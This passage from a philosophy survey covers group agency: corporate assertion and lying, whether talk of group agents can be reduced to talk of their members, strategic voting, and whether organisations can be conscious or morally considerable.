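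Townsend thinks that even the directors know the company's attitudes only indirectly. Each decides how to vote, the procedure produces a result, and they know that result because they know how the procedure works. He contrasts this with a couple working out how much screen time their child should have. If they weigh the evidence together and conclude that two hours a week is enough, that conclusion is already what they think. Schmid (2018), in *The subject of "we intend"*, similarly argues that people who intend something together know this in a way that commits them, much as "I intend" commits one person.

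If this is right, groups come closest to first-person authority when they are least likely to hold a view that no member holds. The couple can say "we think" with authority because they reached the conclusion together. But each employee who voted for the pay sacrifice would have to add that they personally disagreed.

### Group assertion and group lies

A company can assert something without first-person authority. Lackey (2017), in *Group Assertion*, distinguishes two ways groups make assertions. The members may coordinate, like stranded tourists who together write "We Need Help" in the sand. More often, someone with the authority to speak for the group does so, and she need not be a member. A university department might hire a lawyer to make statements about a lawsuit. Lackey argues that in such a case the group itself makes the assertion, even if no member asserts the same thing. Garibay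 Garcia, in *Authority and group assertion*, rejects this division, partly because it fails to cover some cases.

Lackey denies that a spokesperson's authority depends on acceptance. She imagines a police chief in a deeply sexist town who has the sole power to appoint a spokesperson and chooses a woman, Jane. The other officers object and the public refuses to listen. Lackey thinks Jane still speaks for the department, because its rules gave her the authority. She also imagines a recruit who joins the department only to undermine its sexist policies. He is a member, but it would be empty to say that he accepts them.

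Lackey is arguing against Ludwig, who holds that a spokesperson's status depends on acceptance by the group and its audience. The examples are less of a problem for Pettit, since officers can acquiesce in an appointment they dislike. But suppose Jane announces that the department will reopen an old murder case, and every officer refuses to work on it. On Lackey's view, the department has said that it will reopen the case, but on Pettit's view it does not intend to, because nobody will act on Jane's words.

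We need that distinction to explain how companies lie. In *Group Assertions and Group Lies*, Marsili (2023) starts from a common definition on which a group lies if it asserts something it believes is false and intends to deceive its audience about it. His examples include Volkswagen, which cheated emissions tests between 2008 and 2015 with a device that let it sell cars emitting up to 40 times the pollution allowed in the United States. The company lied about the emissions and later lied again by denying that it had cheated.

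If a company's official statements always settled what it believed, Volkswagen would have come to believe that its cars were clean by announcing it, and the announcement would not have been a lie. Lackey has raised this kind of objection to accounts of group belief based on joint commitment. *Group belief reconceived* summarises it as the charge that these accounts can't distinguish a group's beliefs from its lies and bullshit. The same objection applies to Pettit unless he separates the voice that members follow from the one that outsiders hear. The engineers who designed the device were plainly not relying on the company's public claims about emissions, since they assumed that the cars would fail an honest test.

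Lackey's own solution is to treat belief differently from assertion. On her account, a group believes something only if a significant share of its operative members believe it on grounds that fit together. A company therefore can't avoid the charge of lying by officially adopting a convenient belief. But this also means that an organisation can't believe something no member believes, even though it can assert something no member asserts. Someone who accepts her account has to reject the claim that the employees' company believed it should make the sacrifice.

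Marsili thinks Lackey's definition of assertion includes too much. He imagines Nicotella, a company that knows the battery of its new e-cigarette can explode. The board tells the marketing department to claim only that the smoke is safe, which is true. Nicotella misleads its customers without lying. Lackey's definition depends on what the speaker intends to convey, so it wrongly counts the implied claim that the e-cigarette is safe as an assertion. Marsili proposes that a group asserts only what it explicitly presents as true, and that it commits itself to the truth of a claim by presenting it this way. He also thinks a group can lie without intending to deceive anyone.

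### What a company owes

Marsili's definition ties an assertion to the truth of what the group says, whereas Pettit ties an avowal to the group's state of mind. Townsend objects that Pettit's account makes a speaker responsible for the wrong thing. If the manufacturer tells customers that its kettles are safe and one catches fire, they will complain that the claim was false, whether or not the company believed it. A government that promises stricter gun control has likewise committed itself to providing it. Townsend grants that companies often speak mainly to present a picture of themselves, which suits Pettit's account. That account also handles promises better than assertions, because Pettit describes a group as pledging that it will act. Still, the kettle company could intend to investigate right up to the deadline and break its promise to do so because its staff lost the file.

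Even a commitment to act, in Pettit's game-theoretic sense, need not be an obligation to anyone. The company stakes its reputation with all its customers, but it made the promise to one of them. If she writes to say that she no longer cares about the kettle, she releases the company from its promise. Its reputation is still at stake, however, because other customers who know of the promise may think less of the company for dropping the investigation. If instead nobody else ever learned of the promise, and the company could ignore it without harming its reputation, the customer would still not have released it.

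Virtual commitments narrow the gap. If everyone expects companies to keep their promises, and the kettle company has never objected, it can hardly tell the customer that the rule doesn't apply to it. But the obligation then depends on that rule, and we still need to explain why a general expectation gives this particular customer a claim. In *The Birth of Ethics*, Pettit tries to explain in naturalistic terms how creatures like us could have acquired ethical concepts, including fitness to be held responsible. If he succeeds, commitment in the thin sense might be part of the history of obligation, but showing this would take a further argument that his account of group agents does not supply.

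## Can talk of group agents be replaced by talk of their members?

The customer whose kettle caught fire can hold the manufacturer to its promise without deciding what a company is. If pressed, she might say that "the company" is just short for the chief executive who made the promise, the engineer who had to examine the kettle, and anyone else involved. Realists about group agents think no such list could replace the term. Their opponents reply that a good enough list could, if it came with an account of how the people on it deal with one another.

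### The argument from supervenience

List and Pettit's case for realism has five steps:

1. Some groups meet the functional conditions of agency. They have goals, represent their surroundings, and act on those representations.
2. To keep this up, a group needs mostly consistent judgments on connected questions, because it cannot act on contradictions.
3. A group of equals cannot guarantee consistency if it settles every question in the same way, by what its members think about that question alone.
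4. The group's attitudes therefore supervene on the members' attitudes only as a whole, and not proposition by proposition.
5. Knowing what the members think about a question does not, then, tell us what the group thinks about it. To explain and predict what the group does, we have to ascribe attitudes to the group itself.

The pay-sacrifice vote illustrates the fourth step. The same three employees, with the same opinions, commit the company to the sacrifice if they vote on the reasons and reject it if they vote on the proposal. According to Moen's *Eliminating Group Agency* (2021), it is crucial to the realist case that two groups can form different attitudes even though their members' attitudes are identical. This is compatible with supervenience as long as the facts about the members include which procedure they accept. Even a thorough survey of their opinions about the danger, the guard,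 the pay and the sacrifice would omit that fact.

Different opinions can also lead to the same decision. Three people can vote yes or no on three premises in 512 ways. In 64 of these, every premise gets a majority of yes votes, so the company accepts the sacrifice. If everyone votes honestly, all three employees reject the sacrifice in six of these 64 patterns. A supplier who wants to know whether the company will order a guard doesn't need to know which of the 64 occurred.

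However, the step from the fourth claim to the fifth is open to doubt. One short rule covers all 64 patterns: the company accepts the sacrifice if at least two employees vote for each premise, and otherwise rejects it. Someone who knows this rule and the nine votes can work out the decision without mentioning the company's beliefs. Dependence "as a whole" is still dependence on the members, and an individualist can describe it. Realists need a further reason to think that explanations must refer to the group's own attitudes.

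### Tollefsen and the patterns we would miss

Deborah Tollefsen's interpretivism supplies such a reason. She relies on Dennett's distinction between three ways of predicting what something will do, which Moen explains in *Redundant Group Agency* using the example of a computer. From the "design stance", we expect an L to appear on the screen when we press the L key, because the designers wanted it to. From the "physical stance", we may know that someone has spilled water on the keyboard and expect nothing to happen. But if the computer is playing chess, tracing its circuits would take far too long, so we do better to take the "intentional stance", assuming that it knows the rules and wants to win, and asking what a good player would do in its position.

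A rival of the kettle manufacturer who wants to predict its response to a price cut faces a similar choice. She could find out what each manager thinks and how they make decisions. Or she could assume that the company has noticed the cut, wants to keep its customers and can't sell at a loss for long, and conclude that it will bring out a cheaper model. According to Tollefsen, people who appeal only to the attitudes of individuals miss "real patterns of social behavior", and organisations "really have beliefs". For an interpretivist, if the second method is reliably the best one, there is no further question of whether the company only behaves as though it had beliefs.

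The intentional stance is an efficient way to predict what organisations do, but Moen reports that Dennett thinks it is justified only if it gives us predictive power that no other strategy can provide. Interpretivist realism could therefore turn out to be false of a particular organisation, if looking at its members gave better predictions. Tollefsen also thinks that people who deliberate in an organisation adopt its point of view rather than their own. If they often don't, that is a further problem for her approach.

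### Pettit's replies to the charge of fiction

Pettit (2014), in *Group Agents are Not Expressive, Pragmatic or Theoretical Fictions*, replies to three ways of treating group agents as fictions. One is Quinton's view that talk of group agents is metaphorical, which makes them expressive fictions. Pettit accepts this for the bond market and the electorate, which have no procedure for forming a view, but rejects it for organised groups. When the employees' company accepts the sacrifice, no member favours it, so the metaphor has no member's attitude to stand for.

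A group agent is a pragmatic fiction if the agency really belongs to some distinct person or set of people, whose decisions we treat as the group's. This is clearly true of a group run by a dictator. Hobbes extended this view to assemblies but, as Pettit objects, an assembly's majority decisions may contradict one another, leaving no coherent view to treat as the group's.

Both replies rely on the discursive dilemma, which many groups may not face for years. As long as the directors' majority opinions are consistent, one can read every statement about the company's view as a statement about the majority. A realist would have to answer that the company was organised to depart from those opinions if they ever conflicted with one another, even though they never did.

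Group agents are theoretical fictions if they are only a convenience in models. Scholars of international relations, for example, may assume that one country wants to cut its defence budget and will do so if it believes its neighbour will too, without supposing that countries have minds. Pettit replies that if ascribing attitudes to a group reliably makes sense of what it does, its agency is not fictional. He compares members to neurons, since we couldn't recognise a person's intentions by looking at her brain cells either. The strength of this reply depends on how good the alternative explanations are, and critics of realism about group agents have tried to provide better ones.

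### Ludwig on shareholders and their proxies

Kirk Ludwig's *Do corporations have minds of their own?* (2017) offers a deflationary account of talk about corporations. He chose a difficult case for his view, because several features of corporations seem to resist any translation into talk about people:

- A corporation can exist in perpetuity, although everyone in it will die.
- It could have had entirely different members. Other people might have bought all the shares, but a particular set of people could not have consisted of other people.
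- It can sue its own shareholders, and they can sue it.

Ludwig begins with simple sentences such as "The partners carried the piano downstairs." On his analysis, this means that there was one carrying of the piano, to which each partner, and nobody else, contributed. It doesn't mention a carrier in addition to the partners. The analysis needs more to cover institutions, because most of a company's owners contribute nothing to the contracts it signs. Ludwig therefore adds two ideas, the status role and the proxy agent.

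A banknote can pay a debt because people collectively accept that it can. Philosophers following Searle call this kind of function a status function. Unlike a banknote, a judge has to do something to perform the function, such as reach verdicts. Ludwig uses the term "status role" for positions like the judge's, whose holders perform their function partly by acting intentionally in the role.

Some status roles allow their holders to act for others. Ludwig (2017), in *Proxy Agency*, defines this as one person's or group's act counting, under the right conditions, as something another has done. When a corporation's lawyers file the papers for bankruptcy, the corporation files for bankruptcy, and when the Senate ratifies a treaty, the United States enters into it. Individuals also use proxies. If a woman gives her brother power of attorney and he signs the contract to sell her house, she has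 sold it. We need her, her brother and the rules to explain the sale, but no third agent.

Ludwig identifies the corporation with its shareholders, for whom directors, managers and employees act as proxies. "Shareholder" is a role that different people can hold at different times, which helps explain how a corporation can outlast its members. "The American president has had a veto since 1789" is about successive presidents. In the same way, "the company has made kettles since 1950" can be about whoever held the shares in each year. The company could also have had different members, because other people could have held the role, just as somebody else could have been president.

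Lawsuits between a corporation and its shareholders are harder to explain. If there are many shareholders, they can sue one of their number through a lawyer, as the members of a club might sue someone for an unpaid subscription. But if a company has a single shareholder and a liquidator sues her in its name to recover money for its creditors, she would seem to be suing herself. The House of Lords faced nearly this situation in 1896, when the liquidator of a boot-making company claimed in its name against Aron Salomon, who owned all but six of its 20,007 shares. The Lords treated the company as a separate legal person from Salomon.

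Ludwig could reply that something can be separate in law without having a mind of its own. Suppose a man owes his late aunt £1,000 and is also the executor of her will. He has to pay the money from his own account into the estate's, and the heirs can complain if he doesn't. The law gives him two sets of rights and duties and keeps the accounts apart, although the estate isn't an agent. Much of what makes corporations look independent of their members could be bookkeeping of this kind.

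Identifying an organisation with the people behind it works less well when it has no shareholders. One could perhaps identify a church with its congregation, or a state with its citizens, but the Carlsberg Foundation has no members. If we identify it with its trustees, they become both the proxies and the people they act for, and their duty to the foundation becomes a duty to themselves. The scientists who will benefit from future grants can't be the foundation either, since they haven't authorised anyone to act for them. The difficulty also affects ordinary companies, because the foundation is the controlling shareholder of the Carlsberg brewery.

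Ludwig's best option here may be to keep the status roles and drop the identification. "The foundation gave the university a grant" would then be true because the trustees did something that others accept as disposing of money set aside for science. This analysis still mentions only individuals' attitudes. But it no longer specifies whom "the foundation" refers to, so it loses the neat translation that made the account of corporations attractive.

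Acting by proxy is also easier than believing by proxy. The lawyers' filing can count as the shareholders' filing, but an engineer's belief that a kettle is safe does not obviously count as a belief of the pension funds that own the company. A deflationist would have to say that "the company believes its kettles are safe" describes what people in certain roles take for granted when they act for the company. That is plausible in many cases, but it attributes the belief to the staff instead of the shareholders.

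If Ludwig's account succeeds, there are no group attitudes as realists understand them. Many sentences about what companies intend would still be true, but they would concern only human minds, so realists could not use group minds to explain anything. The account could succeed even if nobody could replace those sentences with sentences about members in practice, since the translations might be too long to use.

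### Moen on strategic voting

Moen makes a different argument against realism. He accepts that majority votes can produce contradictory judgments and that groups need a procedure for dealing with this. But he denies that the procedure gives the group control of its own judgments, because members who understand the procedure can exploit it.

In the pay-sacrifice vote, Employee A thinks the danger is serious but opposes the sacrifice because the guard won't work. Suppose she falsely votes "no" on the danger:

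| | Serious danger? | Effective measure? | Bearable loss? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee A | no (she believes yes) | no | yes |
| Employee B | no | yes | yes |
| Employee C | yes | yes | no |
| Majority | no | yes | yes |

The company now concludes that it should not make the sacrifice. Each premise would have passed by two votes to one, so switching any of the six honest "yes" votes to "no" would have reversed the decision. A doesn't need to know how the others will vote, since an extra "no" can never help the proposal to pass. If she cares about her pay and not about the company's reasons, she is safest voting against every premise.

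Moen generalises the point with a distinction from Dietrich and List. Voters with outcome-oriented preferences care most about the group's conclusion, while voters with reason-oriented preferences care most about what it says on the premises. He imagines a committee that will give a junior academic tenure if she is both a good researcher and a good teacher. One member thinks she is both, another thinks she is only a good researcher, and the third thinks she is only a good teacher. Moen expects the following results:

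| Procedure | Members care about the reasons | Members care about the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Vote on the premises | tenure | no tenure |
| Vote on the conclusion | tenure | no tenure |

The two rows are the same, so the members' preferences matter, not the procedure. Once we include those preferences, the apparent difference between the groups disappears, which would undermine the realist claim that identical members can produce different group attitudes.

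The bottom left cell is less convincing than the others. There the second member has to vote for tenure, against his own belief, so that the committee will endorse the candidate's research. But this also commits the committee to praising her teaching, which he thinks is poor. His vote makes sense only if he cares much more about the committee's view of her research than about its view of her teaching. If he wanted the committee to be right about both, he would prefer it to refuse tenure because her teaching is poor. So the choice of procedure may still matter.

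Pettit prefers deliberation, such as the straw vote, to a mechanical rule. Moen replies that this makes matters worse for realism, because members who have learned how the others voted can negotiate for the result they like best. All the reasoning then takes place in individual minds. Under a mechanical rule, members can instead cast votes that don't reflect their views.

List and Pettit know that members may vote strategically. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that, with three or more possible outcomes, any voting rule that isn't a dictatorship will sometimes allow a voter to do better by misrepresenting her preferences. Dietrich and List extended this result to judgments. But a rule that members could manipulate may be safe if none of them wants to. List and Pettit therefore suggest matching the procedure to the members, for example by voting on the premises if the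 premises are what everyone cares about. Moen answers that the members' preferences would still decide the result.

Their other suggestion is to change what members care about, perhaps by creating an ethos in which people approve of honest votes and disapprove of tactical ones. Moen thinks this would work only if members knew one another's real opinions, wanted one another's approval, and disapproved of tactical voting. They are unlikely to disapprove when tactical voting gives most of them what they want. In the pay-sacrifice case, B and C would probably thank A for her false vote.

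Moen concedes that if members preferred to vote honestly, the result would depend on the procedure, and we would have to treat the group as an agent to make sense of it. Whether realism is true would then depend on how people vote. The accounting committee that approved standards in 1995 to satisfy regulators counts against realism, though judges who publish reasons under their own names may have more cause to be sincere. But the concession seems too generous even if members do vote honestly, because we can explain an honest vote just as well as a dishonest one by listing the votes and the rule.

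Realists can better reply that strategic voting explains how a company arrives at a judgment but not the judgment's later effects. After A's false vote, the safety officer may cancel her enquiries about guards and the finance department may remove the item from next year's budget. Neither was at the meeting, but both act on the company's view that the danger is slight, and someone who knows that view can predict what they will do without knowing that A lied. Similarly, if a person comes to believe something through vanity, the belief still explains her actions. Besides, many of the commitments Hess describes at Acme never came from a vote. This reply supports the usefulness of group attitudes, but it doesn't show that the company made up its own mind.

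### When the group believes what its members know to be false

Moen also argues that strategic voting can make groups so unreliable that the intentional stance fails. In his example, three members of a political party vote on whether greenhouse gas emissions cause global warming, whether emissions could be cut without harming the economy, and whether they could be cut without infringing individual liberty too much. The party should support cuts if the answer to all three is yes. All three members believe that emissions cause warming, but one thinks cuts would harm the economy and another thinks they would infringe liberty too much. Neither of these two is sure how the others will vote, so both vote "no" on everything to be certain of blocking the policy. The party therefore denies that emissions cause warming, although every member believes they do.

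This is another way for a group to reach a judgment that no member holds. Unlike the honest vote on the pay sacrifice, it depends on members deceiving one another, and their individual motives fully explain it. Moen points out that an agent with clear evidence should get such a simple question right. Dennett allows for false beliefs, but he requires a special explanation for each error, such as misleading evidence or the effort of finding out more. In the party's case, we can find that explanation only by looking at the members.

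An interpretivist could answer that people also believe what suits them. A smoker may persuade himself that the evidence about cancer is weak because he doesn't want to give up. An observer who knew nothing about the vote could likewise predict, often correctly, that the party would doubt climate science because it dislikes climate policy. Moen replies that only groups consist of agents who plan and deceive. A smoker's neurons don't misinform him to get something for themselves. This difference helps explain why we can understand a committee by studying its members but can't understand a person by studying her neurons. It is less clear that the difference stops the committee from being an agent, since functionalism doesn't require an agent's parts to be of any particular kind.

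Moen is a fictionalist about group agents. *Groups as fictional agents* adopts Dennett's principle of parsimony, on which we should attribute no more intelligence, rationality or consciousness to a system than we need to understand its behaviour. List and Pettit also accept this principle, but Moen thinks it rules out group minds, because we can understand a group's behaviour as that of individuals acting on their preferences. He still finds all three of Pettit's kinds of fiction useful, and he allows that a group may behave predictably enough to make commitments and to function in society as other agents do.

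If Moen's argument is sound, it refutes the claims that we need group attitudes to explain what groups do and that groups control their own judgments. The customer with the burnt kettle could carry on as before, since the company would be predictable enough to rely on. The remaining disagreement between Moen and Tollefsen is partly about economy. Moen wants to posit as few minds as possible, even if that makes some explanations longer, whereas Tollefsen thinks that when a short explanation works for thousands of different arrangements of people, it describes something real.

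### Flanagan's case for non-rational group agents

In *What do aggregation results really reveal about group agency?*, Brian Flanagan (2017) accepts that groups have intentions but thinks that List and Pettit drew the wrong conclusion from their theorem. He starts from a dilemma he also finds in their work, which is that the group intentions people identify cannot all be rational and also all follow from members' attitudes by a rule, such as majority voting. An intention is rational, in his sense, if it fits the agent's beliefs about what would justify the act. List and Pettit assume that group intentions are rational, and infer that some of them do not follow from members' attitudes by a rule.

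Flanagan objects that this inference needs an unstated premise, that we can identify a group's intention without relying on a rule. We can identify a person's intentions without knowing how her brain produces them, because she can tell us. Her spokesman can tell us too, but only because she has told him. A group can speak only through individuals, so any report of its intention traces back to its members' votes rather than to the group itself. The votes show what each member wants, but we need a rule to work out what the group intends, since two votes out of three may be enough to commit one board and not another.

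Flanagan concludes that the group intentions we identify follow from rules, and that some are therefore not rational. He draws his evidence from courts. In *National Mutual Insurance v. Tidewater* (1949), the US Supreme Court upheld a law that let residents of the District of Columbia bring certain cases in federal courts. Three justices thought that Congress had the power to do this although the District was not a state. Two thought that the District counted as a state for this purpose. The other four rejected both grounds. The law survived five to four, although six justices rejected the first ground and seven the second. Justice Frankfurter, dissenting, complained that "conflicting minorities in combination bring to pass a result". Nobody doubts that the Court decided to uphold the law, even though its majority judgments gave it no reason to.

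Flanagan thinks that group intentions must be at least minimally rational. If majorities of a bank's directors preferred Leeds to York, York to Hull and Hull to Leeds, we would hesitate to say that the bank intended to open a branch in any of the three. He therefore proposes a minimal standard that forbids such circular preferences but does not require a group's intentions to fit its beliefs. His position is close to Bratman's view that an institution can intend something without a settled set of reasons.

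List and Pettit could point to the straw vote. Flanagan allows that a group using it might have rational intentions, because it would be reflecting on its own inconsistency. But courts don't usually take a further vote to resolve a conflict, and people still ascribe decisions to them. If there are three ways to remove the conflict, majority voting may also produce a cycle, with each option losing to another. A realist could insist that only groups that revise their judgments successfully are agents. Much of what people say about the decisions of courts and committees would then be false, which is a problem for a theory meant to vindicate such talk.

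Flanagan's claim about how we identify group intentions is harder to accept. He says that behaviour other than speech may reveal someone's anger but not a decision to ban a drug or offer a contract, which seems too strict even for individuals. A rival who sees the kettle company rent a warehouse in Rotterdam, hire Dutch-speaking sales staff and print Dutch instructions may conclude that it intends to sell kettles in the Netherlands, without knowing how its board votes or whether it has one. Flanagan could reply that she is only guessing what the company's rules have produced. But a functionalist would say that the intention is whatever guides the renting, hiring and printing, and she has good evidence of that.

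Flanagan says that the argument, even if sound, undermines the independence of group attitudes from their members but does not flatly refute it, since there might be group intentions that nobody could identify. The argument does not show that group intentions don't exist or that they explain nothing. An organisation could also still intend something that every member rejects. The premise-based procedure is a rule, and employees who followed it honestly would commit their company to a sacrifice that none of them thought it should make.

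## Must an agent be conscious to hold a commitment or to matter morally?

After the pay-sacrifice vote, each of the three employees may feel disappointed, but few people would say that the company also feels something. Functionalists think the company can have a purpose anyway, because they define a purpose by what it does, not by how it feels. One could object that organisations do have experiences, strange as that sounds, or that they have none and therefore only seem to want and intend things.

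Organisations are clearly conscious in the sense of being aware of things. In *What is it like to be a group agent?*, List (2015) separates awareness from experience. An agent is aware of something if it explicitly believes it and can use and report the belief, so the FBI can be aware of a fact during an investigation. List means it literally when he says that his university sleeps through the vacation, when its email servers send automatic replies, and would wake up if the press uncovered a scandal. But awareness doesn't guarantee experience, or phenomenal consciousness. That requires that there be something it is like to be the system, as there presumably is for a bat but not for a table.

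### Is the United States conscious?

Eric Schwitzgebel thinks materialists should accept that some groups have experiences. A materialist, in his sense, holds that people are conscious because the matter in them has the right organisation. *If Materialism Is True, the United States Is Probably Conscious* (Schwitzgebel 2014) starts from two claims that he expects most materialists to accept. The first is that rabbits are conscious, so consciousness doesn't require much intelligence. The second is that aliens who talked and behaved much as we do would be conscious even if their bodies were very different from ours.

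He then invents two such species. Supersquids think with a brain spread over a thousand tentacles, which exchange light signals even when the animal detaches them and sends them off to roam the sea. Antheads look like woolly mammoths, but instead of neurons they have ten million tiny insects in their heads and humps. They love Shakespeare, although none of the insects knows who he was. If both species are conscious, a thing can be conscious even if its parts are separated by gaps or are themselves animals.

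According to Schwitzgebel, the United States has what materialists usually look for, and arguably more of it than a rabbit. It pursues goals and responds to threats. Its army goes round mountains instead of crashing into them, its census counts its people, and its State Department tells other countries what it thinks. Its members also exchange a great deal of information. A human brain has about 10¹¹ neurons with about 10³ connections each, or 10¹⁴ connections in all. The country has about 3 × 10⁸ people, an eye has about 10⁸ light-sensitive cells, and people mostly look at things that people have made. If we count only one part in 300 of this stimulation as communication, the total is

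3 × 10⁸ × 10⁸ ÷ 300 = 10¹⁴.

The calculation is generous, since it could count someone looking at a wall as receiving a message from the painter. Schwitzgebel could give up most of the total and keep his argument, because a mouse has fewer than 10⁸ neurons. He also agrees that quantity isn't enough, since downloading a huge amount of data would not make anything conscious. Critics have therefore focused on how the country's information is organised.

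Andy Clark has suggested that consciousness depends on large groups of neurons firing in very precise synchrony, which people can't achieve by talking. Schwitzgebel replies that we would not deny consciousness to an alien just because signals took hours to cross its brain. David Chalmers raised, without endorsing, the different objection that the United States may do intelligent things mainly because its people are intelligent, and only to a small extent because of how they interact. If an anthead had just two little people in its hump, who discussed what the animal should do, it might behave intelligently, but we would have no reason to suppose that a third mind was present.

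This seems a better objection than Clark's, since it doesn't depend on how fast the parts communicate, but it would be hard to turn into a general rule. Kammerer (2015), in *How a Materialist Can Deny That the United States is Probably Conscious*, proposed a principle that would let materialists resist the conclusion. Schwitzgebel (2016), in *Is the United States Phenomenally Conscious?*, answered that the principle may not exclude actual groups, that it looks ad hoc, and that it makes a group's consciousness depend on details inside its members. Chalmers's suggestion also makes it depend on such details.

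One can also accept the inference and reject the theory of consciousness it starts from. In *Zombies Incorporated*, Olof Leffler says that if a theory implies that corporations are conscious, that may be a reason to give it up. This is more convincing the more weight we give to our sense that corporate consciousness is absurd. Schwitzgebel gives that sense little weight, since physics and cosmology are also full of bizarre claims.

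His argument does not depend on realism about group attitudes. Many philosophers think human consciousness reduces to brain states but still exists. Similarly, the United States might have experiences even if we could explain everything it does by describing Americans. But the argument relies on the country's size and complexity, so little follows from it about a company with three employees.

### Where experience would be

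List thinks the answer depends on what connects a system's functioning to its experience. He goes through several candidates, some of which would allow conscious groups:

| What consciousness depends on | Could a group be conscious? | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Having goals or processing thoughts at all | yes | thermostats might be conscious too |
| Representing one's own mental states | yes | many animals would probably not be conscious |
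| Having a living brain like a mammal's | no, except perhaps if people simulated a brain | it leaves open what it is about brains that matters |
| Sharing information across the system through a central "workspace" | yes | it explains access to information, but not why anyone experiences it |

List prefers the integrated information theory of the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi. According to this theory, a physical system is conscious to the degree that it integrates information, which means roughly that the whole carries information its parts would not carry separately. When one such system is inside another, only the one that integrates the most information is conscious.

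Suppose nine directors spend an afternoon discussing a factory closure. They exchange a few thousand words, while billions of neurons in each director's brain affect one another many times a second. Each brain integrates far more information than the board does, so under integrated information theory the directors are conscious and the board is not. List calls his argument tentative because it depends on this controversial theory.

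List rejects the first candidate in the table partly because we can't be confident that thermostats are conscious. But Tononi's theory allows that a photodiode, a simple device that detects light, could have a tiny amount of consciousness. List could answer that the theory at least attributes far less consciousness to the photodiode than to the bat.

Schwitzgebel argues against Tononi's claim that only the most integrated level of a system is conscious. If enough Americans voted on enough connected questions, the electorate might integrate more information than a voter's brain does. On this theory, all the voters would then lose consciousness. A single postal ballot could cause this, and nobody would behave differently or notice. By the same reasoning, if a company ever became integrated enough to be conscious, its staff would lose consciousness.

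Kramer (2021), in *What it might be like to be a group agent*, argues that List dismissed group consciousness too quickly, because groups could in principle integrate enough information. Kramer and List may not disagree much, since Leffler reports that List denies that existing corporations are conscious but leaves open whether a more complex group could be. List's conclusion about existing companies seems more likely to be right than his argument for it. Chalmers's objection also counts against the view that companies are conscious, and it doesn't depend on any claim about photodiodes.

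### Searle's thirsty lawn

The second question is whether companies can intend anything if they have no experiences. John Searle, who placed we-intentions in individual minds, distinguished three ways we talk about wanting and believing. "I am thirsty" reports a desire that the speaker really has, which Searle calls intrinsic intentionality. A French sentence with the same meaning is also about thirst, but only because French speakers use it that way, so its intentionality is derived. "My lawn is thirsty" ascribes as-if intentionality. The lawn needs water, as a thirsty person does, but it doesn't want anything. Searle thought that if we took such descriptions literally, we would have to say that water running downhill is trying to reach the bottom.

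In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), Searle argued that an unconscious state is a mental state only if it could in principle become conscious. He did not require every belief or desire to be conscious all the time, since we still have beliefs while asleep. His reason was that we always think of things in a particular way. Someone who has never heard of chemistry can want water without wanting H₂O, even though they are the same substance. Searle thought that no description of the person's behaviour could settle which one they wanted, and that the difference must lie in how things appear, or could appear, to them.

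On this view, a company's minutes have derived intentionality, because people wrote them and can read them. The company's desire to enter the Dutch market is like the lawn's thirst. List quotes Raimo Tuomela as holding a similar view, on which group agents have only "derived, extrinsic intentionality". Leffler compares corporations to the zombies that philosophers imagine, which function just as people do but experience nothing. He thinks corporations have no mental states, only states that mimic them.

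A functionalist can reply that companies also represent things in particular ways. Suppose the kettle manufacturer stops buying from a supplier called Brandt because its steel is poor, but keeps ordering handles from Dock Street Metals. Nobody at the manufacturer knows that these are two names for one firm, and its records and purchasing treat them as separate. If an auditor discovers the truth, the buyers will cancel the handles as well, which shows that the company had mistaken one firm for two, a kind of mistake the lawn can't make.

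Searle would answer that the records separate the two names only for the people who read them. Fred Dretske made a related objection to Schwitzgebel. A column of mercury represents the temperature only because we use it as a thermometer, and Dretske thought that national policies similarly depend on the conscious states of others. Schwitzgebel replied that citizens are parts of the country, not outsiders who interpret it. The buyers are likewise parts of the company, and their reading of the records is part of how it works. This makes the company less like a thermometer, but it doesn't meet Searle's condition, since the only conscious understanding still belongs to the buyers.

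### Hess on acting for moral reasons

Kendy Hess's *Does the Machine Need a Ghost?* (2018) argues that a company could be a moral agent without feeling anything, even by Kant's standards, which are among the most demanding. A Kantian moral agent can act on principles that everyone could follow, treats people as ends and not merely as means, gives itself its principles, and follows them because they are right.

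Suppose Acme, her fictional manufacturer, finds out that a cheap solvent is making a supplier's workers ill. Acme has adopted a rule against profiting from such harm. Its staff apply the rule, cancel the contract and accept the loss, although no customer would ever have known. If Acme reliably does this when it is expensive, and revises other policies that conflict with the rule, then the rule guides Acme as a principle guides a conscientious person. Acme feels no sympathy for the workers, but Kant wouldn't count that against it, because he thought that helping people out of sympathy alone had no moral worth.

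But Kant described respect for the moral law as a feeling, though one that reason produces in us. Hess therefore has to separate what the feeling does from what it is like. In a person, respect makes the moral law outweigh self-interest. Acme's rule can likewise outweigh its interest in cheap solvent. Acme then lacks something important only if the felt part of respect contributes something beyond this role.

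Searle would say that an agent must be conscious, and he would object to an earlier step in Hess's argument. If Acme has no mental states, then it has no principles or reasons either, and Hess has described something that only behaves as if it respected the moral law. Hess changes the question from what a mental state is to what a moral agent must be able to do. Her argument doesn't show that Searle is wrong, because it assumes that a company can have a rational point of view without consciousness, which he denies.

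There are good reasons for the change. The workers need to know whether Acme will keep to its rule next year, and conscious experience on Acme's part would not make the rule any more reliable. Even Leffler, who sides with Searle about mental states, says that his own view has little effect on the status of corporations as moral agents. But Hess can offer only the functionalist answer to whether Acme literally intends to protect the workers, and a follower of Searle has no new reason to accept it.

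How much consciousness matters here depends on what "commitment" means. On Searle's view, a company cannot have a stable intention of its own, but it can still owe things, since he thought that people create corporations by declaring that they exist and giving them rights and duties. A company can also have money or a reputation at stake whether or not it is conscious. Gilbert's joint commitments don't require a conscious organisation either, because people with ordinary minds make them together. So the dispute about consciousness bears mainly on whether an organisation can hold purposes, and much less on whether others can hold it to its commitments.

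### What might people owe an organisation?

A moral patient is a being whose interests others must consider for its own sake. Most people who believe in corporate agents deny that corporations are moral patients. Kenneth Silver argued in 2019 that their other claims about corporations should make them less confident in that denial.

Philosophers disagree about what makes something a moral patient, and Silver reviews the main proposals. Some environmental ethicists think it is enough to have goals of one's own that others can help or hinder, and realists about group agency ascribe such goals to companies. Kantians require the ability to reason about what to do, which Hess and Pettit think companies have. Others require the ability to care about things, which a company might do by organising its decisions around its values. Many say that only beings that can feel pleasure or pain matter. Silver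 replies that a company could have states that play the same role as pain, and that we are badly placed to tell whether it feels anything because it is so unlike us. If we wrongly assume that it feels nothing, we may be mistreating a whole class of beings, so he thinks we should keep an open mind.

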